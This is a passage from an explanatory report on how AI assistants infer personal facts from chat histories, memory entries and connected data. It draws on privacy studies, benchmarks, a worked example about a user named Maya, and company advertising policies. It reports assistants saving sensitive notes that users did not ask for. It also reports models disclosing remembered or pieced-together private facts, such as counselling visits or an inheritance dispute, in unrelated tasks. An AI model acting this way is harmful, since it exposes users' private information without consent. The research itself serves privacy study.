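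The groups with and without at least moderate symptoms overlapped so much that the best predictor had an AUC of only 0.59. It flagged 95 of the 195 participants who had such symptoms, but also more than 180 who didn't. About 34% of the people it flagged had at least moderate symptoms, compared with 25% of all participants. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that this was too weak for screening.

A better method might do more, for two reasons. The predictor counted types of words, and a strong language model might detect signs that word counts miss. Also, the questionnaire covered the previous two weeks, but the histories could go back much further, so many of the conversations may have come from times when the person felt different. However, most of what people discuss with ChatGPT has nothing to do with their mood, and even a stronger model can't find signs of depression in a history that contains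 none.

### What assistants record and reveal without being asked

A researcher can extract conclusions from someone's chats that an assistant may not normally draw. Evidence of what assistants do without being asked comes from the notes they save and the answers they write.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory entries from 766 ChatGPT users in the same four-country collection. Allowing for spelling mistakes and several languages, they found a command such as "remember this" in the user's message just before the entry in only 4.6% of cases. OpenAI told users on its help page at the time that they were in control of what ChatGPT remembered, but the system chose nearly all of the entries itself. The entries come from ChatGPT's older memory, not the version described in *Dreaming*.

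The paper also reports that 41% of the entries disclosed health information, but this figure overstates the problem because in 62% of those cases the information was the person's age, gender or occupation. The model that classified the entries gave 82% of all entries its lowest score, for no privacy risk. Symptoms and stigmatised conditions, such as drug addiction, appeared in 260 entries, or 3.7%.

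Those 260 can still matter a lot. One entry, which the researchers altered to protect the user, recorded a persistent dry cough and a slight fever in the evenings. The user probably wanted help with a brief illness, but the note could influence answers long after the cough had gone.

An assistant can also mention a remembered fact in the wrong setting. The CIMemories benchmark tests this by giving a model an invented person's memories and a task, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. Each fact has a label for whether it belongs in that task. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports violation rates as high as 69% among leading models available in 2025. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that training a model to be more helpful can make the problem worse, for instance by leading it to bring up an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

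In CIMemories, the sensitive facts are already in the memory. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested facts that a model had to piece together. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A later session includes a directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The model has to combine all three sessions to learn that the user is going to counselling there on that date.

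The researchers wrote 288 invented histories of this kind. They gave a small open model an ordinary task that did not require the secret and told it not to volunteer private facts. With the full history, the model revealed the complete secret in at least two of three attempts for 22.9% of cases. With six memory systems that each passed on at most five items, the rate was between 5.9% and 13.9%.

The model could make the connection only if it could tell that the facts belonged to the same person. Replacing the names and codes that linked the records cut disclosures from 25.6% to 8.7%, even though the service, place and date remained. A privacy filter that checks each note separately would therefore miss much of the risk.

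These rates may not apply to commercial assistants. The model completed no more than about a fifth of the tasks to the judges' satisfaction, and a more capable one might be better both at inferring the secret and at not revealing it. The test also counts only what the model wrote, so it would miss a secret that the model inferred but did not reveal.

In Sehgal and colleagues' histories, which come from real use, ChatGPT suggested professional help in 16.9% of health and mental-health exchanges with people who had at least moderate symptoms of depression, and in 16.0% of those with other people. It either didn't detect the difference between the two groups or detected it and didn't act on it.

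### Whether more reasoning helps

Current models can reason for longer before they answer, which might help them combine scattered clues about a person. Zaman and Garimella say their model became more accurate when it wrote two or three sentences of explanation before guessing. That is very little reasoning, though, and a model can also write a fluent explanation based on a stereotype.

Yang and colleagues switched longer reasoning on and off, but they measured disclosure instead of accuracy. When one of the memory systems supplied everything it had stored, reasoning cut disclosures from 14.9% to 5.2% for a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but raised them from 14.9% to 17.4% for a newer model with 27 billion. Reasoning can help a model find a connection, and can also help it leave out a connection that doesn't belong in the answer. Neither paper shows whether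 longer reasoning makes profiles more accurate.

### A month of recipes, sleep and a lease

Suppose Maya uses an assistant for a month. She asks for cheap dinners for two and a tart recipe without soft cheese or raw egg. On ten nights she says she has woken at three and asks how to get back to sleep. She also pastes in her lease, asks how to end it early, and asks for a list of two-bedroom flats.

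In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), a model rates its confidence at 0.9 or higher for explicit facts, 0.6 to 0.89 for clearly implied ones, and lower for weaker guesses. The table sorts some possible conclusions similarly.

| Conclusion | Status | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Maya wants to leave her flat early | Stated | |
| She has been waking at night | Stated | |
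| She lives at the address in the lease | Strongly implied | She has already moved out |
| She lives with someone | Strongly implied | A friend often comes to dinner |
| She is short of money | Speculative | She is saving for a deposit |
| She is an anxious person | Speculative | The bar downstairs is noisy |
| She is pregnant | Speculative | She is cooking for a pregnant friend |
| She is separating from her partner | Speculative | They are moving together |

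The stated facts are valuable on their own. A removal company would pay to reach someone who wants to leave her flat, even without a personality profile of her. The speculative conclusions are more sensitive but much less certain, and some conflict with each other.

Likelihood ratios, used in the hook-turn example, also apply here. Suppose that 4% of women Maya's age are pregnant, so the odds are 4 to 96. If avoiding soft cheese and raw egg is eight times as common among pregnant women, the odds rise to 1 to 3, or 25%. If bad sleep multiplies the odds by 1.5 and looking for a second bedroom multiplies them by 2, they become even, or 50%. But if a noisy bar explains both the bad sleep and the move, those two clues don't change the odds, and the probability stays at 25%.

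Asking about the same problem many times can also make a model too confident. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a personality profile after each new piece of evidence. It averages the old estimate and the new reading, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance, a measure of uncertainty. A reading that the model makes with confidence *c* has a variance of 1 − *c*.

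Suppose that Maya's neuroticism starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.25. Her first question about sleep leads to a reading of 0.8 with a confidence of 0.6, and so a variance of 0.4. The new estimate is

(0.5/0.25 + 0.8/0.4) / (1/0.25 + 1/0.4) = 4/6.5 = 0.62.

After ten such questions, the estimate would reach 0.76 and the variance would fall from 0.25 to about 0.03. The conclusion that Maya was anxious would then seem quite certain, because the formula treats each question as independent evidence. But if the bar kept her awake on all ten nights, the ten questions together reveal little more about her personality than the first one alone.

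Connected data could make this arithmetic unnecessary. A calendar entry for a pregnancy scan would make the pregnancy close to certain, and an email to the council about the bar would explain the sleep and the move. The strongest reason to expect assistants to infer more than trackers is that an assistant may have access to such a record.

If Maya then asks the assistant to draft an email to her landlord, it should use the date in the lease and leave out the tart. It should mention her sleep only if she wants to complain about the noise, so it should ask her.

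### How people react to the inferences

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own histories. Each participant rated about 12 inferences. The participant chose half of them, and the software chose the other half because they seemed sensitive. Participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate, and were mostly more curious than upset.

The accuracy figure is hard to interpret because the researchers did not ask people to judge inferences drawn from someone else's history. A statement such as "feels responsible for keeping work on track" might seem accurate to almost anyone. Some inferences were plainly wrong. In one case, a participant pasted in a job advertisement, and the software treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant.

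Fourteen of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. People disliked being misrepresented, but some accurate inferences bothered them too, such as one about legal records and gender identity. They were least comfortable when an inference was both intrusive and surprising.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 3.8 if the AI company used the inference to improve later conversations, 2.6 if advertisers used it to choose advertisements, and 2.3 if other companies' tools used it to act on the person's behalf. The participants were mostly daily users who knew a lot about AI, so other people may be less comfortable.

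### What the companies do with conversations

ChatGPT users can turn memory off. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that the newer version writes a summary of its information about the user, who can read and correct it. A separate feature shows what information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer and lets the user delete it. These controls make stored material much easier to inspect, but they can't list every inference a model might make from it.

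A deleted chat can remain on the company's servers for some time. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force for several months.

The four companies have taken different positions on advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they saw, starting that December in most countries. It made exceptions for subjects such as health, religion and politics. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It said it matched the advertisements to conversations itself and did not show advertisers the conversations.

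Google said in December 2025 that its Gemini app had no advertisements and that there were no plans to add any, although Google shows advertisements alongside AI answers in its search engine. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of advertisements. A company can change such a policy while it still holds conversations that people had under the old one.

An advertiser can learn about a person without seeing their conversations. If it asks a platform to show an advertisement only to people who are planning to move, it can infer that anyone who clicks on the advertisement and leaves an email address is probably moving. Conversations can therefore supply new information to an advertising system that already uses searches and purchases.

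### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, assistants make inference far stronger, because people tell them things that other companies have to guess, such as Maya's plan to move. Searches also gave the best predictions about people who had typed what was happening to them, and conversations contain many more such statements. Mail and calendars add appointments, bills and bookings that nobody wrote for an assistant.

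On the other reading, the limits found for health and distant outcomes remain. A history full of recipes and spreadsheets may contain little about depression, and no history can record an accident or redundancy that hasn't happened yet. More of the same data often adds little. In Zaman and Garimella's test, when the model settled on the right gender or country, it typically did so within the first 5% of a person's messages.

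The first reading is more convincing for present circumstances and plans that people have put into words. For personality and illness they haven't mentioned, the results so far favour the second, but the researchers used word counts and models much weaker than today's best, so those results could soon be out of date.

The most useful missing study would compare how well people's conversations, searches and purchases each predict their plans. Researchers could ask volunteers to donate all three, have a model predict from each what the volunteers will buy or do in the next three months, and then check the predictions. The study of 212 users with both kinds of history shows that people will donate the data, but it tested only attributes the volunteers already had.

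Researchers also need to test what an assistant can infer from mail, calendars and files, adding one source at a time to measure how much each contributes. They should run the same tests with a leading model, with long reasoning switched on and off, and check its answers against facts the volunteers supplied beforehand. They could mix in inferences about strangers to find out how much of the apparent accuracy comes from statements that fit almost anyone.

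Outsiders have a harder time measuring what assistants infer unasked, because an inference can affect an answer without appearing in it. Researchers could give an assistant two invented histories that differ only in the clues to a pregnancy, make the same requests with each, and compare the answers and advertisements. Only the companies can measure how often such inferences affect what real users see.
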